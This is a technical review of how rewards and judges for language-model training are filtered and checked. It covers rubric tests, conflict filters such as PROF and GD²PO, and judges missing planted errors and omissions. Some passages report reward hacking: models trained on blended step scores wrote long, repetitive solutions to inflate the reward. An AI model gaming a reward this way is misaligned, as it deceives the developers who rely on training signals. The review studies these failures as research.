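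*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pass-or-fail test to shorter rubrics. Its model first lists each response's strengths and faults, with quotations as evidence, and then turns the important differences into criteria. With an untuned Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step and 85.8% with CDRRM's method. This supports writing rubrics in two steps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

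In another experiment, Liu, Yang and colleagues randomly removed a few criteria from each example in existing rubric data, where most examples had at least seven, and then retrained a reward model. Accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant. If so, a rubric tested as a whole can pass even when several of its criteria contribute nothing. The high baseline may have hidden some of the effect, since a model can get easy pairs right with an incomplete rubric.

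*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to image generation and editing. A model writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair of images, and another step checks whether judging the pair by each rubric reproduces the label. The model revises any rubric that fails, and discards it only after a fixed number of failed revisions. The paper calls this check a "weak safeguard" against self-reinforcing errors.

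Repeated attempts weaken the check. If a useless rubric had an independent 50% chance of matching the label on each attempt, three revisions would raise its chance of passing from 50% to 94%. The method then merges the rubrics that pass into one for the whole task, so a criterion that explained the choice between two particular images can affect every later comparison. The final rubrics raised the accuracy of three judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points on four benchmarks, but those gains reflect the whole method, not just the check.

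### What each kind of test can miss

An invented example shows how testing a whole rubric can go wrong in both directions. Each number is the chosen response's score on a criterion minus the rejected response's, and the judge adds these numbers up.

| Criterion | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no false claims | +3 | +2 |
| Answers every part of the question | +1 | −1 |
| Uses headings | −2 | −3 |
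| Total | +2 | −2 |

In pair 1, the rubric reproduces the label, so the filter keeps all three criteria, including the headings criterion, which favored the wrong response. In pair 2, the headings criterion causes the rubric to miss the label, and the filter also discards the accuracy criterion, even though it favored the right response in both pairs. Testing each criterion on its own over many pairs would show that the accuracy criterion is more reliable than the headings criterion.

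An example in *CDRRM* has a similar problem. A user asks for an executive summary of a company, and the rejected response stops in the middle of a sentence. The rubric requires a complete summary, which alone settles the comparison, but it also forbids unrequested headings and bullet points. The rubric passes because both criteria favour the chosen response, even though a summary with headings can be good.

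Testing criteria separately has the opposite weakness, because some criteria are useful only alongside others. Suppose that in half of all pairs the responses are equally complete and people choose the shorter one 80% of the time. In the other half, the longer response is more complete and people choose it 80% of the time. The shorter response then wins 50% of all pairs, so the filter drops brevity as a criterion. Yet a rubric that puts completeness first and uses brevity to separate equally complete responses would be right on 80% of pairs. A win rate near 50% therefore can't show whether people don't care about length or care about it only when other things are equal.

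A developer can combine the two approaches by removing one criterion at a time from a rubric and measuring how the judge's accuracy changes on held-out pairs. In the example, this would keep brevity and drop the criterion on headings if that criterion lowered accuracy overall. The method takes more work because every removal requires a new set of judgments, and two criteria that duplicate each other would both look unnecessary.

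### Criteria for one user

A criterion can also agree with human preferences in only half of all pairs because people disagree about it. If half of users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, pooled data will show no preference for either. A developer who wants to personalise a model can instead test each criterion against one user's past choices. One user might choose the shorter answer in 80% of comparisons and another in 20%, and the filter would keep brevity for the first user only.

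One person's history provides far less evidence than a public dataset. Suppose a developer has 20 recorded choices from a user and keeps any criterion that matches at least 14 of them. A criterion that matches the user's choices 80% of the time in general would have a 91% chance of passing. An irrelevant one would have about a 6% chance, so if the developer tested 40 irrelevant criteria, two or three would probably pass. If each criterion applied to only ten of the choices and had to match at least seven, about seven of the 40 would pass.

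The developer can reduce these false matches by writing the criteria from earlier choices and testing them on later ones. If a language model writes the criteria after seeing all the choices, it can produce an explanation that fits the user's history but doesn't predict what the user will choose next. The developer can also test the criteria on other users' choices, since a criterion that predicts everyone's choices equally well isn't personal. Even a criterion that passes both checks shows only what the user tends to choose. If a user usually picks answers that agree with them, a criterion that rewards agreement would pass whether or not those answers are true.

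## Filtering individual responses whose scores conflict

ALaRM's component filter removes an aspect reward entirely, based on its overall record, so it also loses the cases where that reward was right. A response filter keeps every reward and drops only the responses, or pairs of responses, on which the rewards conflict. Training then does not push the model toward or away from the dropped responses.

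Suppose a holistic judge scores a fluent answer highly, but a factuality reward gives it a low score for a false claim. If a component filter has already removed the factuality reward, training reinforces the false claim. A response filter drops the answer instead, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the claim, even though the factuality reward detected it.

Some response filters use a trusted coarse signal, usually a check of the final answer, to interpret conflicts between scores. Others treat all rewards equally and drop any response whose scores conflict.

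### Using step scores to choose responses

In mathematics, an outcome reward is reliable about the final answer but can reward faulty reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of them counterfeit. The task is to find the fewest weighings that will identify the counterfeit. The model's response begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. These wouldn't balance even if all four coins were genuine, so the response's later deductions have no support. It still earns the full reward because its final answer, two weighings, is correct.

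A process reward model could catch the faulty weighing, but it makes errors of its own. Ye and colleagues therefore use its scores only to choose which responses to train on. Their method, the process consistency filter (PROF), gives each response a score:

consistency = (average step score − penalty) × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty applies only to responses with only one step or too many steps.

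PROF generates more responses than it needs and divides them into a correct group and a wrong group. It then chooses how many to keep from each group to make the final mix as even as possible, and ranks the two groups separately. In this invented example, it keeps four of eight responses and no penalty applies.

| Response | Final answer | Average step score | Consistency | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
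| 1 | Correct | 0.92 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 2 | Correct | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 3 | Correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | No |
| 4 | Correct | 0.55 | 0.55 | No |
| 5 | Correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.30 | −0.30 | Yes |
| 7 | Wrong | 0.50 | −0.50 | Yes |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.75 | −0.75 | No |

GRPO then trains on the four kept responses using only their outcome rewards, which gives the two correct ones an advantage of +0.87 and the two wrong ones −0.87. Response 5, which may have reached the right answer by luck, gets no credit. Response 8, perhaps a sound argument with a slip in the last line, gets no blame. (The example follows the paper's stated aim of dropping wrong answers with sound steps. Its printed algorithm keeps the wrong answers with the lowest consistency, which would be responses 7 and 8.)

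If PROF ranked all eight together, the top four would all be correct. Their rewards would be identical, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Ye and colleagues tried a joint ranking after subtracting the average from the step scores. This still removed too many wrong answers, probably because wrong answers often contain several sound steps, and did worse than every other version they compared.

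### How well PROF works

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. The model reached 49.9% with the outcome reward alone, 47.3% with the average step score added to that reward, and 51.7% with PROF.

The blended reward failed because the model learned to exploit the step scores. It wrote long, repetitive solutions whose many easy steps raised the average, and its outputs lost their variety. PROF limits this problem because step scores can only affect whether a response is kept. Training still somewhat favors high step scores, since correct answers with high step scores are reinforced more often than correct answers with low ones.

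More than two thirds of PROF's average gain of 1.8 points comes from the 40-question AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. On the 30-question AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 17.5%. The gains of about two points on each of the three larger benchmarks are better evidence that PROF helps. PROF has to generate and score extra responses, but it kept its lead when Ye and colleagues compared the methods using the same amount of compute.

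Another version ranks only the correct answers and drops wrong ones at random. It scored 50.6% on the 7B model but beat the full version on a smaller Qwen model and on Llama-3.2-3B. On Llama, it scored 25.4%, compared with 23.6% for the outcome reward alone and 22.7% for the full version. Dropping both correct and wrong answers at random barely helped. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing better-reasoned correct answers.

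### Faults in the trusted signal

Ye and colleagues had Claude review about 2,000 responses that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote before this training. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct final answers. Dropping the half of these correct-answer responses with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, while dropping a random half would have removed about 50%.

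Out of 1,000 correct responses, about 263 would be flawed. The filter would drop 173 of these along with 327 sound ones, so nearly two thirds of the dropped responses would be sound. The flawed share would fall from 26% to 18%. This loss of sound responses is acceptable if generating more takes little compute.

ALaRM counts a disagreement against the aspect reward, while PROF counts a correct answer with weak steps against the response. In PROF, the step scores reveal flawed reasoning that the coarser check of the final answer misses, even though that check is reliable for judging whether the answer is correct.

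Claude found flaws in 8% of correct test responses from the model trained on outcomes alone and in 6% of those from the model trained with PROF, a small improvement. Outcome training alone may have removed most of the flawed reasoning, although the figures from before and after training come from different samples.

### Two ways to use step scores without dropping responses

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, and before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced only wrong answers for 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset. In these groups, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, compared with the group average. If a group has both correct and wrong answers, VeriGate uses only the final answers.

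VeriGate raised the 1.5B model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8%. The paper reports a gain of about 20%, but this is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark. Using step scores on every problem gave an accuracy of 21.7%, lower than ordinary GRPO. VeriGate's step scores never contradict the final answer, so they can't correct for bad reasoning that reaches a right answer.

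Agrawal and colleagues also found that step scores matched correctness fairly well on an easier benchmark but much less well on harder ones, where many correct solutions scored low. PROF would drop those solutions. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it may filter out valid but unusual methods, but PROF's gains were still largest on the hardest problems.

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) keeps every response and, at each step, adds the standardised step score to the outcome reward minus the group's average. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. A step that scores 0.9 in a wrong answer gets 1.38 − 0.50 = +0.88, so training still encourages it. A step that scores 0.2 in a correct answer gets −1.04 + 0.50 = −0.54, so training discourages it. The step scores can therefore outweigh the final answer, a result that VeriGate rules out.

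PRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 61.2% to 64.4%. Adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, so blending the two helped here, although it hurt in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Ding and colleagues stopped training early, perhaps before the model could learn to exploit the scores. When they trained a 7B model on step scores alone, its responses became short, meaningless strings.

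### Filtering without a trusted signal

GD²PO, by Liu and colleagues, drops conflicting responses without determining which reward is right. It computes a separate advantage for each reward, as GDPO does, and then applies one of two rules. The sign rule drops a response if any two of its advantages have opposite signs, ignoring zeros. The cancellation rule divides the absolute value of the weighted total by the sum of the absolute values of its parts, as in the earlier example about the sea, and drops a response if this ratio is at or below a threshold.

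Suppose a response has advantages of +1.2 for correctness, +0.9 for format and −0.2 for length, with equal weights. The total is 1.9 and the absolute values add up to 2.3, so the ratio is 0.83. The sign rule drops the response because its length advantage is slightly negative, while the cancellation rule, with a threshold of 0.8, keeps it. If the length advantage were −1.5, the ratio would be 0.6 / 3.6 = 0.17, and both rules would drop the response.

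With only two equally weighted rewards, the rules are almost the same. Two opposing advantages pass a threshold of 0.8 only if one is more than nine times the size of the other.

GD²PO also gives less weight to prompts that lose many responses, by multiplying the contribution of each remaining response by the fraction kept. If two responses out of eight remain, each counts a quarter as much, so the prompt has roughly a sixteenth of the influence of one that keeps all eight. In the two-answer example about the sea, one answer scores higher on factuality and the other on completeness, so the sign rule would drop both and the model would learn nothing from the question.

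Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly on tool calling, in which a model must request the right program with the right arguments. One reward scored the correctness of the call, another encouraged longer reasoning, and some runs added a third for format. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on API-Bank, a tool-calling benchmark, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs. The unfiltered column shows the better of the GRPO and GDPO results.

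| Model and rewards | Unfiltered | Sign rule | Cancellation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two rewards | 51.46 ± 3.24 | 52.96 ± 3.95 | 52.36 ± 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, two rewards | 61.57 ± 1.96 | 62.88 ± 1.56 | 62.35 ± 1.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two rewards | 57.05 ± 3.06 | 58.79 ± 4.95 | 58.79 ± 5.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three rewards | 55.34 ± 2.63 | 54.47 ± 3.12 | 56.01 ± 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, three rewards | 60.50 ± 3.11 | 60.80 ± 2.56 | 60.97 ± 1.37 |
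| Llama-3.1-8B, three rewards | 60.70 ± 2.01 | 61.37 ± 1.42 | 62.75 ± 2.95 |

Eleven of the twelve filtered results are higher than the unfiltered ones, but nearly all the gains are smaller than the variation between runs. With two rewards, the sign rule leads by an average of 1.5 points across the three models, with a standard error of about 1.2. These results suggest a small benefit but do not establish one.

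Liu and colleagues also trained models on separate rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. The sign rule raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 5.600 to 5.703, and both rewards went up. They report no spreads for these results, and they used the same reward models for training and scoring.

### Conflict during training

In tool calling with two rewards, the share of responses with conflicting signs fell quickly during training for some models, while for others conflict lasted longer or peaked later. Adding the format reward increased conflict early in training. Conflict between usefulness and harmlessness continued throughout training.

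One likely reason for the decline in tool calling is that models soon earned nearly the full length reward. When every response in a group has the same length score, the length advantages are all zero and can't conflict with anything. Usefulness and harmlessness have no such ceiling, so the filter may matter for only part of a tool-calling run but keep removing data throughout a safety run.

### Filtering preference pairs

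In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a fixed dataset of response pairs. They train mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. A pair is consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective. In HelpSteer2, a helpfulness dataset, the preferred response did not score higher than the rejected one on harmlessness in 40% of pairs.

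They started with a model trained to be harmless and then trained it for helpfulness on different parts of another dataset, UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests. The helpfulness win rate comes from comparisons with the model before any preference training.

| Data for the helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
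| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New pairs with the best and worst average reward | 74.6% | 66.9% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Filtering preserved harmlessness but reduced the gain in helpfulness from 36.4 points to 7.5. Part of the loss may reflect the smaller dataset. But training on the conflicting pairs alone gave the largest helpfulness gain in the table, so those pairs clearly contained a lot of information about helpfulness, though they also made the model less safe.

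Xu, Tong and colleagues recovered most of the loss by generating eight new responses to each prompt, adding the original two, and choosing the consistent pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. Requiring consistency improved harmlessness by about ten points and helpfulness by about four over choosing new pairs by average reward, which is the best control. The requirement is useful when a developer can look for better pairs, but it worsens results if it only removes existing ones.

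Such pairs become scarce as the number of rewards grows. If K rewards were independent and never tied, they would all prefer the same response in 2 × (1/2)^K of pairs, which is 50% for two rewards, 6% for five and 0.006% for 15. Sixteen responses to a prompt make 120 pairs, so 20,000 prompts would give only about 150 consistent pairs for 15 rewards. *STAGE* (2026) reports an attempt of this size that yielded fewer than 2,000 training examples, or less than one for every ten prompts. That is still more than independent rewards would give, presumably because real rewards overlap.

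### Correct responses that the filter drops

In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the responses that GD²PO's sign rule dropped when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on tool calling. With two rewards, 23.22% of the dropped responses exactly matched the correct tool calls, and with three, 27.33% did. The rule drops a response with the right call but shorter reasoning than its group's average, because such a response has a positive advantage for correctness and a negative one for length.

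Each run generated about 410,000 responses. The rule dropped 9% of them with two rewards and 14% with three. The correct responses it dropped were 2% and 4% of the total, respectively. We don't know what share of the kept responses were correct, so we can't say whether the rule drops correct responses more often than wrong ones. But it does discard some cases that the correctness reward had already settled.

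Whether the filter drops a response also depends on the other responses in its group. Suppose a response scores 3 for correctness and 0.6 for length, and the other three score as follows.

| Other responses (correctness, length) | Group averages | Signs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (3, 0.4) | 2, 0.50 | +, + | Keep |
| (1, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (3, 1.0) | 2, 0.65 | +, − | Drop |

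One longer response reverses the decision, even though the response being tested hasn't changed and still beats two of the others on both rewards. In Xu, Chen and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the group from four responses to 64 changed the decision for 16% of responses with two rewards and 27% with three. Replacing the other members of a four-response group changed it for 9% with two rewards and 16% with three.

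A dropped response can therefore still be useful in a direct comparison. With two rewards, 88% of dropped responses could be paired with another response in the group so that one of the two was at least as good on both rewards and better on one. GPDPO keeps GD²PO's filter for the ordinary update and adds a separate loss that trains the model on these comparisons.

Many of the comparisons, however, provide little information about the task. In the two-reward run, 56% were between responses that were equally correct but differed in length. In only 12% was one response better on both correctness and length.

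GPDPO's calls were correct more often than GD²PO's in all four combinations of model and rewards, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Each accuracy comes from a single evaluation on 597 questions and has a standard error of about two points, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any one lead. GD²PO did worse in this rerun than in the original paper. It beat both unfiltered methods on Qwen3-1.7B but lost to GRPO in both tests on Qwen3-4B.

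### Why conflicting pairs can be informative

When two rewards agree on a sample, the second adds no new direction to the first. Only samples on which they disagree show how much of one quality a response gives up for another. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) objects to keeping only the samples on which two rewards agree because this removes every example of a trade-off.

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost by excluding conflicts. Their method, OGC-DPO, chooses which preference labels to collect, where each label covers one objective for one pair of responses. It selects labels that should change the model most without repeating earlier ones. Each model received 1,800 labels over six rounds.

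Excluding conflicting pairs and using the same budget for other pairs lowered the average reward in all nine tested combinations of three models and three datasets. The largest drops were for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. Without the exclusion, conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the method's choices on that dataset and 58–80% on HelpSteer, which has five objectives.

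In the paper's explanation, q is the model's probability of preferring the first of two responses, and p is an objective's probability of preferring it. The expected update from a label is proportional to the gap between q and p. If two objectives have p = 0.8 and p = 0.2, no value of q matches both. At q = 0.8 the gaps are 0 and 0.6, and at q = 0.5 they are both 0.3. If both objectives have p = 0.8, the expected update from the pair is zero once q reaches 0.8.

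This shows that a conflicting pair always provides some training signal, but not that the signal is useful. At q = 0.5, labels from the two objectives push the model in opposite directions with equal strength, so they cancel if the model trains on both with equal weight. GD²PO was designed to avoid this problem.

Vu and colleagues show with examples that the usefulness of this filtering depends on what the conflict is about. In one, a user asks how to make a phishing website more effective. One response refuses and offers help with a legitimate site, while the other only refuses. The first scores 16.87 higher on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness. Both responses are safe, and the model can learn from the pair how to refuse helpfully, but a filter based on signs drops it because the two score differences have opposite signs.

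In another pair, both responses use nearly the same words to refuse to give a senator's home address. Their scores differ by 0.25 on helpfulness and by 2.69 in the opposite direction on harmlessness, probably only because of phrasing, but the sign rule treats this pair the same way as the phishing pair.

The cancellation ratio doesn't solve this, because it measures how far rewards cancel and ignores the size of the differences. Computed directly from the differences with equal weights, it is 0.46 for the phishing pair and 0.83 for the two refusals, so a threshold of 0.8 would drop the useful phishing pair and keep the trivial pair of refusals. GD²PO normalises scores within a group first, so its numbers would differ, but normalising can make a trivial difference look large.

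The nine drops in reward also need some caution, because the same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results. On HelpSteer, the full method beat random selection by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale where the models scored about 70, so differences there are small whatever the filter does.

### Why the experiments disagree

Liu and colleagues found that dropping responses with conflicting scores helped slightly, and Vu and colleagues found that it hurt. One difference is the task. In tool calling, length is a side goal that models soon satisfy, so they learn little from responses where it conflicts with correctness. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is what the model has to learn to handle. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because GD²PO also improved usefulness and harmlessness together. That experiment trained on prompts from Alpaca,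 a set of mostly everyday instructions that probably raise fewer serious safety questions than PKU-SafeRLHF does.

The training methods also differ in how much they lose by dropping an example. GD²PO generates new responses at every step, and in Xu, Chen and colleagues' runs its sign rule removed only 9–14% of them. OGC-DPO has 300 labels per round, and on two of its three datasets at least half of the pairs it would have chosen were conflicting. It also trains with a method designed to combine objectives that push the model in opposite directions. The unfiltered methods compared with GD²PO add up the rewards or advantages, so a response whose rewards nearly cancel would have had little influence on their training anyway.

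GD²PO drops a response that scores above its group's average on one reward and below it on another, but still trains on the rest of the group. The exclusion in Vu and colleagues' test removes the whole pair when the objectives favor different responses, including any clear label for either objective. A response that GD²PO drops can still beat a particular rival on both rewards, in which case the other filter would keep the pair.

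Dropping responses with conflicting scores is often wasteful when a developer trusts one reward more than the others. If software can confirm that a tool call is correct, a short response with the right call should rank above a long one with the wrong call, as it does in CONCUR. PROF differs because its step scores provide information that the answer check doesn't.

The examples from Vu and colleagues suggest that a developer without a trusted reward could filter pairs by the size of their score differences. Dropping pairs whose scores are close on every reward and keeping those with a large difference on at least one would remove the two near-identical refusals and keep the phishing pair. Whatever the filter, the developer would still have to decide how much harmlessness to trade for helpfulness.

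## Errors that overall judgments miss

If a holistic judge misses a type of error, an aspect reward that catches it will disagree with the judge in about half of the pairs where the responses differ in that error. The disagreement will be more frequent if flawed responses tend to have other qualities the judge scores highly. Either way, the filter will probably drop the aspect. Predicting which aspects a developer would lose therefore requires knowing which errors judges miss. The most direct test is to add one error to a good response and see whether the judge's score falls.

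### Planted errors in research reports

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) applies this test to deep research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. The researchers used a language model to introduce a specific error into agents' work with one small change. Two annotators then confirmed that the edited version contained the error and the original did not. The benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs of original and edited versions, covering 17 types of error. The error is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its use of search and other tools in 132, and its final report in 200.

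Some changes are tiny. One swaps two citation numbers, and another turns "selenate" into "selenite", a different compound, in a sentence about fertilisers. The planted omissions are larger. One question asks how a United Nations target on water and sanitation connects with other development goals. The original answer lists the connections goal by goal. The edited answer replaces the list with a remark that reads smoothly but contains almost no information, saying that the research literature "converges on this broad interconnectedness".

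The researchers tested 14 language-model judges, which scored the two versions separately, as a reward model would. A judge passed only if it gave the original a higher score. When judges read the whole work and scored several properties of it, the best of them passed on 45.7% of the reasoning errors, 54.5% of the tool-use errors and 47.5% of the report errors. These rates can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip, because ties counted as failures. Qwen3-32B passed on none of the reasoning errors, almost certainly because it usually gave both versions the same score.

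Ties are likely when a judge rates long documents on a short scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges rating single responses from 1 to 10 often scored the preferred responses above 8. Two of the judges gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8. If nearly every response gets 7, 8 or 9, one unsupported paragraph in a long report will rarely change the score.

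REFLECT also varied how much of the work a judge scored at once, and whether the judge gave one overall score or separate scores for properties such as relevance and factuality. The table shows how often four judges detected the errors in final reports.

| Judge | Whole report, one score | Whole report, several scores | Part of report, one score | Part of report, several scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
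| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Giving the whole report one score is closest to what an ordinary holistic judge does, and it was the least sensitive method for all four judges. The pattern was similar for reasoning errors, where scoring a single step instead of the whole process raised GPT-5.4's detection rate from 22.9% to 56.4%. Scoring several properties separately did not raise it further.

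The improvement probably overstates what an aspect reward would achieve in training. The judges that scored parts seem to have been shown the edited passage directly. A developer wouldn't know which passage contained the error, so they would have to score every passage, and averaging those scores would dilute the error's effect again. An average of several scores also has a finer scale than a single score, so it produces fewer ties. But the results suggest that judges can recognise many of these errors when shown the relevant passage, and that overall scores miss them.

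### Local and global errors

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at detecting omitted evidence, incomplete coverage, poor wording and repetitive searches when they judged parts of the work, but better at detecting drift from the topic and shallow reflection on earlier findings when they judged the whole. One planted example of drift, in an answer about what drives Ethiopian universities to adopt digital technology, replaces a sentence about infrastructure and digital literacy with one about the design of learning software. The new sentence is reasonable by itself, but the problem is clearer in the context of the full answer.

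Each of these error types has only 28 to 40 pairs, so a detection rate has a standard error of up to nine points and small differences mean little. Still, the pattern suggests that an overall judge is a better check on a relevance reward than on an evidence reward, even though ALaRM's filter, which used UltraRM as the judge, rejected the relevance reward.

Checking claims against sources was a particular weakness. GPT-5.4 detected an agent's wrong choice of tool in 10 of 11 pairs, but its detection rate was 37% when the agent's claims had no support in the sources the agent had retrieved.

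The REFLECT benchmark measures sensitivity to single errors, which isn't quite the same as good judgment. One edit changes "admits" to "admit" in a discussion of differential equations, and a judge could reasonably give the original and edited versions the same overall score. Equal scores are harder to defend when the edit removes the evidence for a report's main conclusion, but REFLECT's accuracy figures give both missed errors the same weight.

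### Missing information

Omissions seem to be especially hard for language-model judges to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes that AI software drafts from recorded medical consultations. Their main evaluation used 495 pairs, each consisting of a correct note and a copy with one error. The error was a removed fact in 293 copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The judge read the transcript and scored each note. A tie earned half credit, so chance level was 50%.

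Eight simple judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model, scored the correct note higher in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with omissions. The design that did best on omissions was explicitly told to check completeness and combined eight scores for each note. It reached 94% on additions and alterations, but only 68% on omissions of clinically critical facts.

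Suppose one aspect reward detects false statements perfectly and another detects omissions perfectly. By these figures, counting ties as half, the best design would agree with the first on 94% of the relevant pairs and with the second on 63%. A filter that required 75% agreement would keep the first and drop the second, although neither makes any mistakes. In ordinary training pairs, the two responses differ in many ways, so both rates would probably be lower.

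Fox and colleagues suggest that judges miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to point to. Their most successful remedies, which support this explanation, have the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note. One such prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes, while the best of the eight original designs flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. The remedy works by turning the holistic judge into something close to an aspect scorer for completeness, the kind of scorer that a filter based on the original judge would reject.

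The eight designs had to answer without reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores. But a Gemini-family judge whose reasoning couldn't be turned off had a similar gap, scoring 95–96% on additions and alterations and 55–68% on omissions. Fox works at Composo, which uses one of the other tested judges in its product, and that judge scored only 52% on omissions.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, roughly the same share as for factual errors. Both rates are low, and they come from a different task.

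### What human ratings leave out

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) covers chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Annotators rated the accuracy of each whole answer on a three-point scale and then marked the sections that contained errors. GPT-5 also looked for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed the sections on which these sources disagreed.

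The correlation between an answer's average overall rating and its share of erroneous sections was −0.39, where −1 would mean that ratings fell in a straight line as the share of erroneous sections rose. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible rating had at least one erroneous section. When every section of a one- or two-section answer had an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

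Some of this is noise, since the annotators' overall ratings hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16). A standard correction estimates what a correlation would be without random rating error by dividing it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If two people rated each answer, the reliability of their average would be about 0.28, and the corrected correlation would be about −0.74. By this rough estimate, the average of many people's ratings would reflect the errors fairly well, so a developer could reduce the problem by collecting more ratings per answer.

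But the correction assumes that annotators miss errors independently, which seems doubtful. GPT-5 flagged 389 sections that no annotator had marked. An individual annotator found only about a fifth of the errors in the final reference labels, even when going through the answer section by section. The annotators probably missed some of the same errors, in part because of limited knowledge or attention rather than the format of the overall rating.

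The share of erroneous sections also weights a dangerous claim the same as a minor citation error, while a sensible overall rating would not. The medical experts considered the error major in 35% of their initial judgments on disputed sections. Cecil and Freedman also found that the experts often disagreed with the fact-checkers, so the error labels are uncertain.

Ratings from everyday use correlate even more weakly with detailed errors. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,446 AI-drafted clinical notes that clinicians had rated from 1 to 5. Language-model judges, which didn't see the ratings, checked each note for six kinds of defect. A combined defect score fell as ratings rose, but the correlation was only −0.15. Notes with the top rating still omitted about 21% of the relevant facts from the consultation, and about 6% of their sentences had no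 support.

The 21% figure is not far above the rate for notes written by experts. The researchers also had clinicians review 40 expert-written reference notes from a public dataset, and after resolving disagreements with the automated judges, they counted 17.8% of the case facts as wrongly left out. The top-rated AI notes may therefore be about as complete as expert-written ones. The automated judges also report too many omissions, as only 56% of those they reported in the public notes matched the clinicians' original labels.

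The production notes came from one site, the ratings were optional, and the researchers work for Suki AI, which sells this kind of software. A clinician may also rate a note 5 because it needs little editing, without comparing it with the conversation. If a developer used such ratings as the trusted coarse signal, a completeness reward could look unhelpful because the raters had never checked for completeness.

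Asking people for separate scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers often conflated criteria such as correctness and relevance, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser.

### When overall judgments do better

Detailed scoring can also perform worse than an overall verdict. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 legal tasks in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers by varying six qualities together: depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. For each task they evaluated, 51 practising lawyers either compared pairs of answers overall or scored the answers one at a time on a detailed rubric written by legal experts.

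The overall comparisons favoured the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, versus 4.7 for a rubric score. When the researchers repeated the test with eight language-model judges, overall comparisons did better than rubric scores with every judge.

This seems to conflict with REFLECT because the two benchmarks change different things. In the legal tasks, all six qualities rise and fall together, so a lawyer who notices only clarity will still tend to pick the better answer. REFLECT changes only one property. The difficult cases for the filter look more like REFLECT's, because aspects conflict when a response is better in one way and worse in another.

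The lawyers saw two answers side by side when they compared them but scored each answer separately on the rubric. Some of the comparison's advantage may come from seeing both answers at once, which a developer could also arrange for individual criteria.

Length is the larger complication, because the higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore took 300 comparisons, replaced the lower-quality answer with a new version longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge them again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

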